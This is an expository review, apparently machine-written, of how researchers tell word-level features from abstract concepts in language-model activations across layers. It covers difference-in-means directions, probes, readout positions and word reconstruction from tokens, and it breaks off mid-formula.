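# Telling word-based features from abstract concepts by how they are represented across a language model's layers

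## What makes a concept direction lexical or abstract?

A language model turns text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and does all its computing on them. Researchers have found that many properties of text correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. Texts with a property lie further along its direction than texts without it. Emotions are a much-studied example. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) describes recent work as having established that models represent individual emotions as approximately linear directions, which researchers can recover by subtracting one average vector from another.

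Suppose a researcher wants to find such a direction for happiness. She runs happy and unhappy texts through a model with a few dozen layers, and at layer 2 she finds a direction that separates the two groups almost perfectly. At layer 30 she finds a similar direction that works equally well. Some difference between the texts is therefore available almost from the start and seems to change little in later layers, but these results don't show what the difference is. The direction may track the word "happy", the pleasantness of words like it, or the fact that somebody in the text is happy. Similarly, Keeman (2026) notes in *AIPsy-Affect* that when a classifier reacts to "I am furious", the model may have represented anger or only registered the word "furious", and the result looks the same either way.

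Developers want to use concept directions as monitors, for example to flag deception or harmful requests. A monitor that tracks trigger words will miss the same content when it is phrased differently. It will also raise false alarms. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that classifiers of malicious prompts flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions like "How to kill a Python process".

### From tokens to directions

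A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's input embedding, a fixed vector, so "happy" has the same input embedding in a wedding speech and a letter of complaint.

What happens next has a standard description, which goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the input embedding, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in:

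h₀ = input embedding

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attention output of layer l + feed-forward output of layer l

The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Attention copies information from one token's residual stream into another's, and it is the only way context reaches a token. A model with no layers could at best guess the next token from the current one (Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack").

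The models discussed here predict text from left to right, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The vector at "happy" can therefore reflect the "not" in "She was not happy", but it can't reflect the phone call in "She was happy until the phone rang" at any layer. Only the vectors at later positions can. What a measurement captures therefore depends heavily on the readout position, which is the token or tokens whose activations (the values in the residual stream at a given layer) are measured. This might be the emotion word itself, the last token, or an average over the whole text.

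The simplest way to get a concept direction is to subtract averages. With n₊ happy texts and n₋ unhappy ones, the difference-in-means vector at a given layer is

d = (1/n₊) Σ h(x⁺) − (1/n₋) Σ h(x⁻)

where x⁺ runs over the happy texts, x⁻ over the unhappy ones, and h(x) is the activation at the readout position. Any new text then gets a score, d · h(x), which says how far it lies along the direction. The main alternative is a linear probe: a classifier, usually logistic regression, that learns one weight for each coordinate of the activation. Its weights also form a direction. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, tried both on the adjectives in template film reviews. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle.

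Which texts are subtracted can matter more than which method is used. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotions, including "happy", in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about each emotion, averaged the activations over every token from the fiftieth onwards, and subtracted the mean over all the emotions. The resulting "happy" vector captures what distinguishes happiness from other feelings, including other pleasant ones. Subtracting unhappy texts from happy ones instead gives something closer to a general axis from bad to good.

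Neither method favours meaning over wording. A probe can reach a high score by memorising which words go with which label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out. For a difference-in-means vector that averages over whole texts, one can say exactly what happens before the first layer. The residual stream there holds only input embeddings (leaving aside the position signal that some models add), so the formula reduces to

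d = Σ (p(w) − q(w)) · e(w)

The sum runs over the vocabulary, e(w) is the input embedding of token w, and p(w) and q(w) are the token's average shares of the happy and the unhappy texts. The sum reflects only how often words appear in the texts, so it can separate the two groups only by their words. From layer 1 onwards, context can enter the vectors, but the method doesn't guarantee that the direction depends on it.

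### Four things a direction might track

Words have meanings even outside a sentence, so a two-way choice between "lexical" and "abstract" is too coarse. It helps to separate four levels, which five reports of one event are enough to do. The first report is "She was happy about the letter." The second replaces "happy" with "glad", and the third replaces it with "not happy". The fourth describes the event without an emotion word: "The university's letter came on Tuesday. She read the first line twice, ran down to the kitchen and showed it to her mother." The fifth is a Spanish version of the fourth: "La carta de la universidad llegó el martes. Leyó la primera línea dos veces, bajó corriendo a la cocina y se la enseñó a su madre."

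The lowest level is word identity, that is, which word or token is present, regardless of what it means in context. A direction that tracks the token "happy" scores high on "happy", "not happy" and "happy hour", but does not respond to "glad".

Word-level meaning is a property that a word shares with its synonyms, such as the pleasantness of "happy", "glad" and "delighted". It is already present in the input embeddings, before any layer processes them. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) took ten pairs of antonyms for each of 28 scales, such as kind to cruel. They subtracted the embeddings within each pair, scaled the differences to equal length and averaged them to get a direction for each scale. They then measured how closely the embeddings of 301 other words aligned with each direction, and compared the results with ratings of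 those words from a survey of 1,750 people. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A direction at this level treats "glad" like "happy", but it also treats "not happy" like "happy" because the pleasant word is still there.

Word-level meaning can cross languages. Ries, Deas and McKeown (2026), in *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure*, compared the representations of emotion terms from several languages in three models and found that they cluster by meaning. A direction that responds to "feliz" as it does to "happy" may therefore still represent only the meaning of the word. This is why the Spanish version above contains no emotion word.

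A contextual property depends on what the text says, so it can change while a given word stays the same. Negation is the easiest example. Sofroniew and colleagues compared statements that a speaker was feeling some emotion with statements that the speaker was not. In the early layers, the matching vector was about equally active at the emotion word in both versions. By the late layers, it had fallen to near zero in the negated version and stayed strongly positive in the other. In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found that the score of negated words on an axis from bad to good changed sign between layers 1 and 10 in 78 to 100% of 27 examples, depending on how they had found the direction. The score plausibly reverses, rather than falling to zero, because this axis has an opposite end, whereas a vector for one emotion among 171 does not.

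A direction can pass that test and still depend on the format of the prompt. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied seven relations between words, such as "is the opposite of", and presented each as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. They summed the outputs of the few attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer) with the largest effect on the model's answers. The resulting vectors reliably encoded the relation within one format, but the open-ended and multiple-choice vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles, so a vector from multiple-choice prompts represented something closer to "opposite, in a multiple-choice question" than to "opposite".

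An abstract property is a contextual property that the model represents in the same way across wordings, formats and languages. Opiełka and colleagues define abstraction similarly, as encoding the relation while discarding surface details. They did find other heads whose outputs grouped by relation across all three formats, but those outputs still kept a trace of the format, so abstraction is better treated as a matter of degree. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* gives a practical version of the criterion from neuroscience, in which a variable has an abstract format when a linear classifier trained under some conditions still works under conditions absent from its training. For happiness, that could mean training on English sentences with emotion words and testing on the Spanish story.

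The table sets out the score each text should receive if the direction tracks one level and nothing else.

| Text | Word identity | Word-level meaning | Contextual, tied to wording | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She was happy about the letter" | high | high | high | high |
| "She was glad about the letter" | low | high | may drop | high |
| "She was not happy about the letter" | high | high | low | low |
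| The event without emotion words | low | low | may drop | high |
| The same event in Spanish | low | low | may drop | high |

All four agree on the first row, and most collections of happy and unhappy text consist largely of cases like it, because happy texts contain happy words. The researcher therefore cannot tell what either of her two equally good directions tracks. The direction at layer 2 might track pleasant words and the one at layer 30 the reported situation, while accuracy is equally high at both and the layer-wise profile (the curve of the measurement over all layers) stays flat.

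### Invariance and sensitivity

The other rows cover two kinds of change. Some change the words but keep the meaning, and an abstract direction's score should stay the same (invariance to wording). Others change the meaning but keep the words as similar as possible, and the score should change (sensitivity to meaning). An abstract direction needs both properties, because a direction can easily have either one without representing the concept. A direction that gives every text the same score is invariant, and one for word-level meaning passes any test that only swaps synonyms. A direction that only detects the word "not" separates "happy" from "not happy" without representing happiness. Adding "not sad" to the test would reveal this, because the direction would score it like "not happy".

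Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, combine the two requirements in one test. Each item has three texts: an anchor, a paraphrase with the same meaning, and a distractor that shares many of the anchor's words and means something else. The model passes if

D(anchor, paraphrase) < min { D(anchor, distractor), D(paraphrase, distractor) }

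where D is the distance between two representations. With "She was happy about the letter" as anchor, the paraphrase could be "The news delighted her" and the distractor "She was not happy about the letter". Rizwan and colleagues apply this to whole activation vectors, but it carries over to a single direction if D becomes the difference between two scores. Word identity then fails, because the anchor and the distractor share their key word. Word-level meaning fails too, since all three texts contain a pleasant word and score about the same.

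A vector can consist mostly of word information and still contain a direction that carries almost none, so we learn little about a single direction by measuring the whole vector, and vice versa. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied words that occur both as nouns and as verbs, such as "walk". They split the words' average representations into a part for the word, a part for the grammatical class, and a remainder specific to the combination. In six models, the word's part was the largest, and it still made up 66 to 85% of the total at the deepest layer. But at that layer, less than 1% of the word's part lay along the direction that separates nouns from verbs.

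There is evidence of both invariance and sensitivity in the emotion vectors of Claude Sonnet 4.5. As evidence of invariance, the "happy" vector responded to a parent's message about a daughter's first steps, which names no emotion. For sensitivity, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a message from a user who feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and varied only the dose. The "terrified" vector was more active in the late layers at 8,000 milligrams, a life-threatening amount, than at a safe 1,000. The two messages differ by one digit, which has no emotional meaning by itself, and the early layers showed no systematic difference at that token.

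Pairs as clean as that are rare, since changing a text's meaning almost always requires changing some of its words. Keeman wrote 192 short stories that convey an emotion without naming it and paired each with a neutral version of the same scene. In one story, a man finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund, and the papers lie "across the floor where he'd thrown them". In the neutral version, the fund has grown by four percent and the papers lie "across the table where he'd sorted them". Neither version contains an emotion word, but a sentiment scorer that uses a word list still told the emotional stories from the neutral ones better than chance, because of ordinary words such as "died" and "wrong". A direction that separates these pairs does not depend on the names of emotions, but it could still depend on the meanings of the other words in the scene.

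## How is a layer-wise profile measured?

The researcher in the happiness example found directions at layers 2 and 30 that worked equally well and looked similar. Both judgements depend on how she measures. There are several ways to measure how well a direction works and several more to compare directions between layers, which can give different results for the same model. All of these methods start with a layer sweep.

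### The sweep, step by step

A researcher first needs two classes of text that differ in the property and in as little else as possible, because a difference-in-means vector picks up every difference between them. In *From Stories to Features* (2026), Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues had language models write stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as hardiness and helplessness. For each pair, language and genre, the writing model made up a shared situation and wrote two stories from it, one for each side. This gave 1,000 stories per side.

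Next, she runs every text through the model and stores the activation at the readout position after each layer. One run of a story through a 36-layer model gives 36 vectors. She then computes a difference-in-means vector or trains a probe at each layer, using only that layer's activations. The directions at different layers are therefore separate estimates, and when researchers say that a direction "rotates", they mean that these estimates differ.

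The texts being scored must not have been used in the fit. Gangloff (2026) shows in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* that using a text to build its own class's vector inflates that text's score. The vector is an average of N activations and contains 1/N of each, so its dot product with the text's activation h includes an extra ‖h‖²/N. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this term is large enough to raise the scores even of random activations. Gangloff therefore rebuilds the vector without each text before scoring that text. If the texts come in matched pairs, both texts of a pair should also go in the same set, training or test. The last step is to plot each layer's result against its depth.

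Estimating a direction reliably takes more texts than getting a good classification score. Scherbakov and colleagues built vectors from only 8 stories for each side of a pair of opposites, and these separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one.) But two vectors for the same pair, each built from a separate set of 8 stories per side, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, so more than half of their squared length was probably noise. With 128 stories per side, the cosine was above 0.9. A small dataset can therefore give a good accuracy curve even when the directions are too noisy to compare between layers.

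### How well do the classes separate?

Probe accuracy is the share of held-out texts that fall on the right side of a threshold. AUROC needs no threshold because it depends only on how the texts' scores are ranked. If every score rises by the same amount and the threshold stays fixed, accuracy may fall sharply while AUROC stays the same. Neither measure shows how far apart the two groups' scores are. For example, once every happy text scores above every unhappy one, AUROC stays at 1 even if the groups move further apart. A probe can also do well by memorising words, so some researchers report selectivity, which compares the probe with one trained on random labels.

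Separation can keep rising after AUROC has reached 1. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, a study of where in a model concepts become separable, defines it as

S(l) = ‖m₊(l) − m₋(l)‖ / √(½ (tr Σ₊(l) + tr Σ₋(l)))

Here m₊(l) and m₋(l) are the average activations of the two classes at layer l, so the numerator is the length of the difference-in-means vector. The term tr Σ is the total variance of a class, which is the average squared distance of its texts' activations from their mean. The formula divides by the spread because activations can be much larger in late layers than in early ones.

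However, this spread includes variance in directions that have nothing to do with the property. Suppose that at two layers the class means are 1 apart and each class has a total variance of 1.01, so S is about 1 at both. At the first layer, only 0.01 of the variance lies along the line between the means, so the classes hardly overlap. At the second, all of the variance lies along that line, and the AUROC along it is only about 0.76 if the scores in each class are normally distributed. Henry acknowledges this limit and uses S as a convenient approximation.

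### Is it still the same direction?

Directional stability is the cosine between the directions at adjacent layers:

DS(l) = d̂(l) · d̂(l−1)

where d̂(l) is the difference-in-means vector at layer l, scaled to length one. In a companion study, Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, drops the sign, so that a complete reversal counts as no rotation. This is reasonable if only the axis matters, but it would hide a layer after which happy texts score where unhappy ones used to.

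We should expect the difference-in-means vector to change little from one layer to the next by default, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. The vector at layer l equals the one at layer l−1 plus the average difference in what layer l adds for the two classes. It turns sharply only if this addition is large and points in a different direction. Small turns can still add up. If the cosine between adjacent layers' vectors is always 0.9 and each turn is in a new dimension, the cosine between vectors ten layers apart is about 0.35.

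Gangloff found a drift of about this size in vectors for mathematical concepts such as "ring" and "metric space". Vectors from adjacent layers had cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.90, and the similarity faded over 10 or 11 layers. Vectors built from randomly chosen texts drifted at the same rate, so the drift was a property of the residual stream, not the concepts. A stability of 0.9 is hard to interpret without such a baseline.

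Noise in the estimates can also look like rotation, especially if the directions come from probes. A probe may weight one coordinate only to cancel noise in another, and such weights change with the training texts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared five versions of each direction, leaving out a different part of the data each time. For probe weights, the two least similar versions had a median cosine of 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in another. For differences between means, the median was 0.99 in both models. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) similarly checks probes by redrawing the 32 training pairs 200 times at each layer. It counts a direction as stable if the new versions have an average cosine above 0.8 with the original.

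Another approach is to train a probe at one layer and test it on the activations of another. Repeating this for every pair of layers gives a matrix of cross-layer transfer. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and calculated from its choices how strongly it favours each task. They then trained probes at 20 layers to predict these values. The predictions correlated with the calculated values at about 0.6 at layer 2 and up to 0.83 around layer 30. But the probe directions from layers 2 to 17 were nearly at right angles to those from layer 29 onwards, and probes trained in one group of layers predicted poorly in the other.

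Within the later group, some pairs of directions had a cosine of only about 0.5, yet the probes predicted almost as well at each other's layers as at their own. This is probably because two probes' weights can differ mostly in dimensions where the activations barely vary, which lowers the cosine but hardly affects the predictions. Transfer is therefore a better guide than cosine to whether a monitor from one layer would work at another.

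### The pattern among many concepts

If transfer between layers fails, the layers may still hold the same information, because a model can rotate its representation from one layer to another. Researchers can check for this by comparing the cosines between pairs of concept vectors, which rotation doesn't change. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, built vectors in Gemma 2 27B for the same 171 emotions as Sofroniew and colleagues. These vectors give 14,535 pairwise cosines at each layer, which can be correlated with the cosines at another layer. For layers 27 to 34, the correlation with layer 31 was 0.999.

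This number would not change if all the vectors rotated together. For any rotation R,

(R dᵢ) · (R dⱼ) = dᵢ · dⱼ

so every cosine in the list stays the same while every single direction moves. "Happy" would still be close to "glad" and far from "sad", but a probe for "happy" from layer 10 could fail at layer 20. The models in Gangloff's study come close to this case. Over most of their depth, the pattern of similarities between concepts correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 from layer to layer, even though the individual vectors drifted. Much of the drift was shared: a single linear map, fitted to three quarters of the concepts, predicted the vectors of the others four layers later with cosines of 0.79 to 0.91. Assuming no movement gave only 0.58 to 0.79. Since the same texts supply the vectors at every layer, their noise is shared too, and this can inflate the agreement.

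The pattern can change across layers. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compared the 15 pairwise cosines among six emotions across layers in three models that process both text and images. For stories, the similarity between any two of the sampled layers was at least 0.89. For images, the pattern was similar within blocks of layers but changed between blocks. Finding a stable "emotion geometry" is therefore informative, but it does not imply that any one emotion keeps the same direction across layers.

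### Where the activations are read

The readout position has its largest effect at the start of the curve, on the input embeddings before any layer has run. Most texts end in a full stop, which always has the same input embedding. If the researcher reads only the last token, happy and unhappy texts that end in a full stop have identical vectors, so the AUROC on them is 0.5. The average over all tokens is a bag of words, which reflects only how often each word occurs, but that can be enough to tell the classes apart.

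Gangloff measured both curves on the same texts in R1-Qwen-7B, which has 28 layers. The texts were at most 200 words long and covered 136 mathematical concepts. The AUROC measures how well each concept's texts can be distinguished from all the others.

| Readout position | Input embeddings | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 12 | Layer 20 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
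| Average over tokens | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

On the averaged curve, the concepts are already detectable before the first layer, while on the last-token curve they emerge in the first layer and become clearer over the next few. An early appearance on the averaged curve may therefore mean only that the two classes of text use different words. On the last-token curve, it means that attention has already brought in information from earlier positions.

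The information attention adds may still be about words. In the first layer, attention can copy only from input embeddings, so the jump from 0.49 to 0.66 could come from a weighted mix of the words in the text. A slow rise at the last token doesn't prove abstraction either, since it may reflect how many layers the model takes to move word information to that position.

The averaged curve can instead hide what later layers add, because it starts high. When Gangloff compared only texts with similar scores from the averaged input embeddings, the averaged activations from most later layers still reached 0.86 to 0.91 across four models, while the embeddings reached 0.66.

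Vectors averaged over a story's tokens can still reflect its word choice even if the story never names the emotion. In Hollowell's study, the stories avoid the name of their emotion, and the averages skip the first fifty tokens. Even so, the main axis of vectors built from input embeddings alone correlated at 0.48 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, compared with 0.72 at layer 31.

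The choice between two positions at the end of a prompt matters much less. Gilg and colleagues found a best correlation of 0.825 at the marker that ends the user's turn and 0.835 at a marker of the speaker's role. Both markers are the same in every prompt, so, like the full stop, they contain information about the text only after attention moves it there.

### Ceilings, best layers and relative depth

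An easy task produces a flat accuracy curve across layers. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on sentence pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". In OLMo-2 1B, accuracy soon reached about 95% and was high across all 16 layers. To find differences between layers that accuracy didn't show, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and measured how much it took to push accuracy below 60%. Late layers seemed 7 to 15 times as robust as early ones. But their activations were about 8 times as large, so the same noise disturbed them much less. Correcting for size reduced the ratio to about 2.

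When accuracy is nearly the same at many layers, chance determines which one scores highest. Gangloff recomputed the best layer of a 64-layer model on 30 random halves of the texts. It was layer 24 in 10 cases and layer 60 in the other 20. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports similar variation for probes that separate safe from unsafe prompts, with the best layer ranging from 12 to 23 in one model and from 27 to 45 in another as the training prompts changed. Before relying on a statement like "the concept peaks at layer 24", researchers need to check whether the best layer stays the same when the data changes.

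The score at the best layer is also too high if the same data was used to choose the layer. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) computed directions for telling tests from real use at all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, using six training sets. For each set, they picked the layer with the highest AUROC on one benchmark and reported that AUROC, so the 0.829 at layer 24 is partly luck. They also concluded that earlier layers encode the distinction more clearly, partly because a direction at layer 71 reached only 0.642. But that direction came from a different training set, for which layer 71 was the best layer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of the training data.

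A few very large coordinates can dominate a cosine. Suppose two activation vectors both have the value 100 in one coordinate, while their remaining parts have length 10 and are at right angles to each other. Their cosine is 10,000/10,100, or about 0.99. If such a coordinate differs slightly between the classes, it can dominate the difference-in-means vector in successive layers and make the direction look stable. Such a coordinate also inflates the spread in S(l).

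A component that all concept vectors share has a similar effect. When Gangloff used the same set of general mathematical texts as the baseline for every concept, the vectors had an average pairwise cosine of 0.68 to 0.79. Subtracting the mean over all concepts lowered this to about zero. Researchers can also rescale each coordinate to the same variance and check whether the result still holds.

Layer numbering also varies between sources. Henry numbers the first layer's output 0, whereas a widely used software library gives that number to the input embeddings. In the table above, a curve for the averaged readout that started after the first layer would begin at 0.92 and omit the only point showing that most of this separation is present before any processing. Nguyen and colleagues took the activations for their directions before the residual connection, that is, before a layer's output is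 added to the running total. A profile of such activations shows what each layer adds, so it may fall at depths where the residual stream still holds the information.

To compare models of different sizes, researchers often divide the layer number by the number of layers, but the same fraction may not mark the same stage of processing in every model. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, checked which tokens each emotion vector would make more likely if the model used it directly for its output. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, the typical emotion's own name was among the top 10,000 of 256,000 tokens right after the first layer. In the 27-billion-parameter model, this happened only at layer 23 of 46. Size may not be the cause, since Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one but trained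 the biggest from scratch. The definition of a concept's depth also matters. In Henry's data, the typical model's agreement with the average order in which seven concepts appear was 0.05 under one definition and 0.43 under another.

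## Why does word information appear early, and how long does it last?

The residual stream starts as the input embedding, so a probe can identify the word "happy" and pick up much of its word-level meaning before any layer has run. Kozlowski and colleagues point out that the relations between embeddings are part of the model's weights, so they are the same for every text and influence every run.

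Embeddings capture some kinds of meaning better than others. In all six Gemma 2 models Hollowell tested, emotion vectors made from input embeddings alone correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at about 0.5. For arousal, which runs from calm to agitated, the correlation was only 0.13 to 0.18, too weak to tell from chance with 45 rated emotions, though it reached 0.36 to 0.67 two thirds of the way through the models. A direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant texts may therefore appear earlier than one that separates calm from agitated texts simply because embeddings capture pleasantness better. Hollowell did not measure whether the pleasantness direction in later layers is the original one or a new one that correlates with the same ratings.

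### Words made of several tokens

Many words have no embedding of their own. A tokenizer may split "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", and none of these pieces means unhappiness. The model has to combine the pieces into a representation of the word, which researchers call detokenization. Since each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, this representation can form at the word's last piece but not before.

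In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token and split them artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". After each layer, they checked whether the vector at the last piece was closer to the input embedding of the whole word than to any other input embedding. The whole word was often the closest match starting at layer 8 of 32, and the share of words matched peaked at layer 15, at over 80%. The share then declined, possibly because the vector increasingly represents the model's prediction of the next token.

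Words that actually consist of several tokens have no such embedding for comparison, so Kaplan and colleagues instead inserted the last token's vector into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases. For 23% of the words, no layer's vector worked. Models can even rebuild words from single characters. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) fed text to several models one character at a time and found 51 to 97% of the original word tokens in their activations, depending on the model and dataset.

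Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the mechanism by copying activations between runs on pairs of split words that share a piece. From "po" and "or", Llama 2 7B builds nearly the same late-layer vector as from the single token "poor", but from "err" and "or" it fails to build the vector for "error". In 6,409 pairs like this, they copied the second layer's attention output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one. On average, this moved the final vector 53% of the way to the successful word. The output of the attention heads mainly responsible was only weakly similar to the successful word's embedding, with a cosine of about 0.05. The feed-forward part of the layer then combined this output with the embedding of the last piece.

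The same two steps occurred in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested. They took 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary position encoding, which makes attention depend on how far apart two tokens are, and 5 to 10 in models that learn a vector for each absolute position. Words split into more pieces also took longer. In Llama 2 7B, two-piece words were mostly complete by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6. All of these words also exist as single tokens, so rare words may behave differently.

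A rise in accuracy over the first several layers may therefore have nothing to do with abstraction. If one class of texts often contains words like "unhappiness", the direction for that class may become clearer only because the model is joining the pieces of those words.

### What addition does to an early difference

Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, later layers don't automatically erase information about the word. The input embedding is still one term in the sum at the last layer, and any difference between the two classes' average embeddings is still part of their difference-in-means vector.

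Suppose happy texts score on average 1 unit higher than unhappy ones along some word direction. If the scores within each class follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

AUROC = Φ(1 / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. At an early layer with σ = 0.2, the AUROC is about 0.9998. Now let the later layers add only noise that has nothing to do with the class, until σ reaches 0.5. The AUROC falls only to 0.92. The noise has the same average in both classes, so the subtraction removes it and, apart from sampling error, the difference-in-means vector does not turn at all. To bring the AUROC down to 0.75, σ would have to grow to more than five times its starting value.

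So if a model does nothing further with a word signal, accuracy is high from the start and the direction stays stable across layers, as in the happiness example.

A direction can also turn between layers and keep its word component. Suppose the classes differ by 1 unit along the word direction, and a middle layer computes what happened in the story and adds a difference of 1 unit at right angles to it. The difference-in-means vector turns by 45 degrees, so its cosine with the old one is 0.71. If the spread is 0.5 in every direction, the AUROC rises from 0.92 to 0.98. The word direction still accounts for half of the new vector's squared length, although it may look as if a concept has replaced the word signal. One way to avoid this mixing is to analyse what each attention and feed-forward part adds instead of the running total, as *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language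 Models* (2026) does for singular and plural.

The word signal stays in the residual stream by default, unless some component reads it and writes its negative into the stream. Researchers at Anthropic have found evidence of attention heads and neurons that seem to delete information, so we need to measure how closely real models follow this default.

### How readable does the word stay?

Li and Subramani (2025) made the broadest measurements in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, training probes on 25 models in six languages. They ran whole sentences through the models and took the residual stream at the last piece of a word. One probe predicted the word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", and another predicted its inflection, such as past tense. The base form is slightly coarser than word identity, since "walk" and "walked" count as the same. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on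 English text for some of the models, by relative depth.

| Model | Target | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa v3 Large | base form | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2 Small | base form | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 2B | base form | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 6.9B | base form | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 8B | base form | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
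| GPT-2 Small | inflection | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3 8B | inflection | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Word information declines in the later layers of every model, but by very different amounts. At the last layer, a linear probe still identifies about three in four words in the larger left-to-right models, but fewer than one in three in DeBERTa, which processes text in both directions. In Gemma, accuracy dips in the middle layers and then partly recovers instead of declining steadily, and Rizwan and colleagues saw a similar pattern with probes for the exact token.

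Accuracy also depends heavily on the language. Averaged over models, it fell from 0.95 to 0.25 for Turkish, but stayed at 0.6 to 0.8 in the later layers for Russian and Chinese. Turkish words have so many forms that any one form is rare, and the probes made most of their errors on rare words.

Base forms become harder to read in later layers, while inflection barely fades. Li and Subramani caution that part of this contrast may come from the tasks, since there are far more base forms than inflections to choose from. But the base-form task is the same at every layer, so its difficulty alone can't explain the decline.

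The word may still be there in a form that a linear probe misses. Li and Subramani also trained small neural networks as probes, which were only slightly more accurate at most depths. This is weak evidence that the information is hard to extract, because the networks had only 64 hidden units, few for telling so many words apart.

They also ran a control task, in which each word form gets a random label. The probes did nearly as well on it as on the real base forms, so selectivity (the difference between the two accuracies) was low. A probe can learn random labels only by recognising the word forms, so its success here is further evidence that the word can be read from the model's representations, even though low selectivity is ordinarily a reason to distrust a probe. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, the probe still got 63% of the random labels right.

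In the middle layers, probes on the attention outputs identified only about 20 to 40% of base forms, compared with 60 to 90% for probes on the residual stream. This fits the idea that the stream carries the word forward from earlier layers, without attention having to write it again. Li and Subramani probed OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B at different stages of training and found that base forms were easier to identify early in training than later. The fading across layers is therefore learned in these models, and is not just a result of stacking many layers.

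### Same word, different meaning

A probe can find a word even if the word contributes little to the activations. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared the contributions of word and meaning directly. They collected sentences with 407 English nouns and verbs that have several meanings, such as "bank", and formed four kinds of pairs: the same word with the same meaning, the same word with different meanings, synonyms, and unrelated words. For each kind, they measured the average similarity S of the activations at the target word. They then calculated

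R_lex = (S_same word, different meaning − S_synonyms) / (S_same word, same meaning − S_unrelated)

R_lex is positive if a shared word makes activations more alike than a shared meaning does. If a shared word raises similarity by W, a shared meaning raises it by M, and the two effects add up, the formula becomes

R_lex = (W − M) / (W + M)

The word's share of the total effect, W / (W + M), is then (1 + R_lex) / 2. When R_lex is 0, word and meaning contribute equally.

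| Model | First layer | About a quarter | About half | About three quarters | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

In GPT-2, the word's share falls from about 87% in the first layer to just under two thirds in the last. R_lex did not reach zero at any layer in any of the nine models. Even near the output, the representation of "bank" in a financial sentence is on average more similar to that of "bank" in a sentence about rivers than to that of a synonym.

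Ait Hou and Hwa measured the neurons inside the feed-forward part of each layer, not the residual stream. R_lex therefore describes what a layer's neurons respond to, and is only indirect evidence about what the stream still contains. They also calculated R_lex for the raw input embeddings. A word has the same embedding whatever it means in context, so (ignoring inflected forms) both same-word similarities are 1 and the formula reduces to

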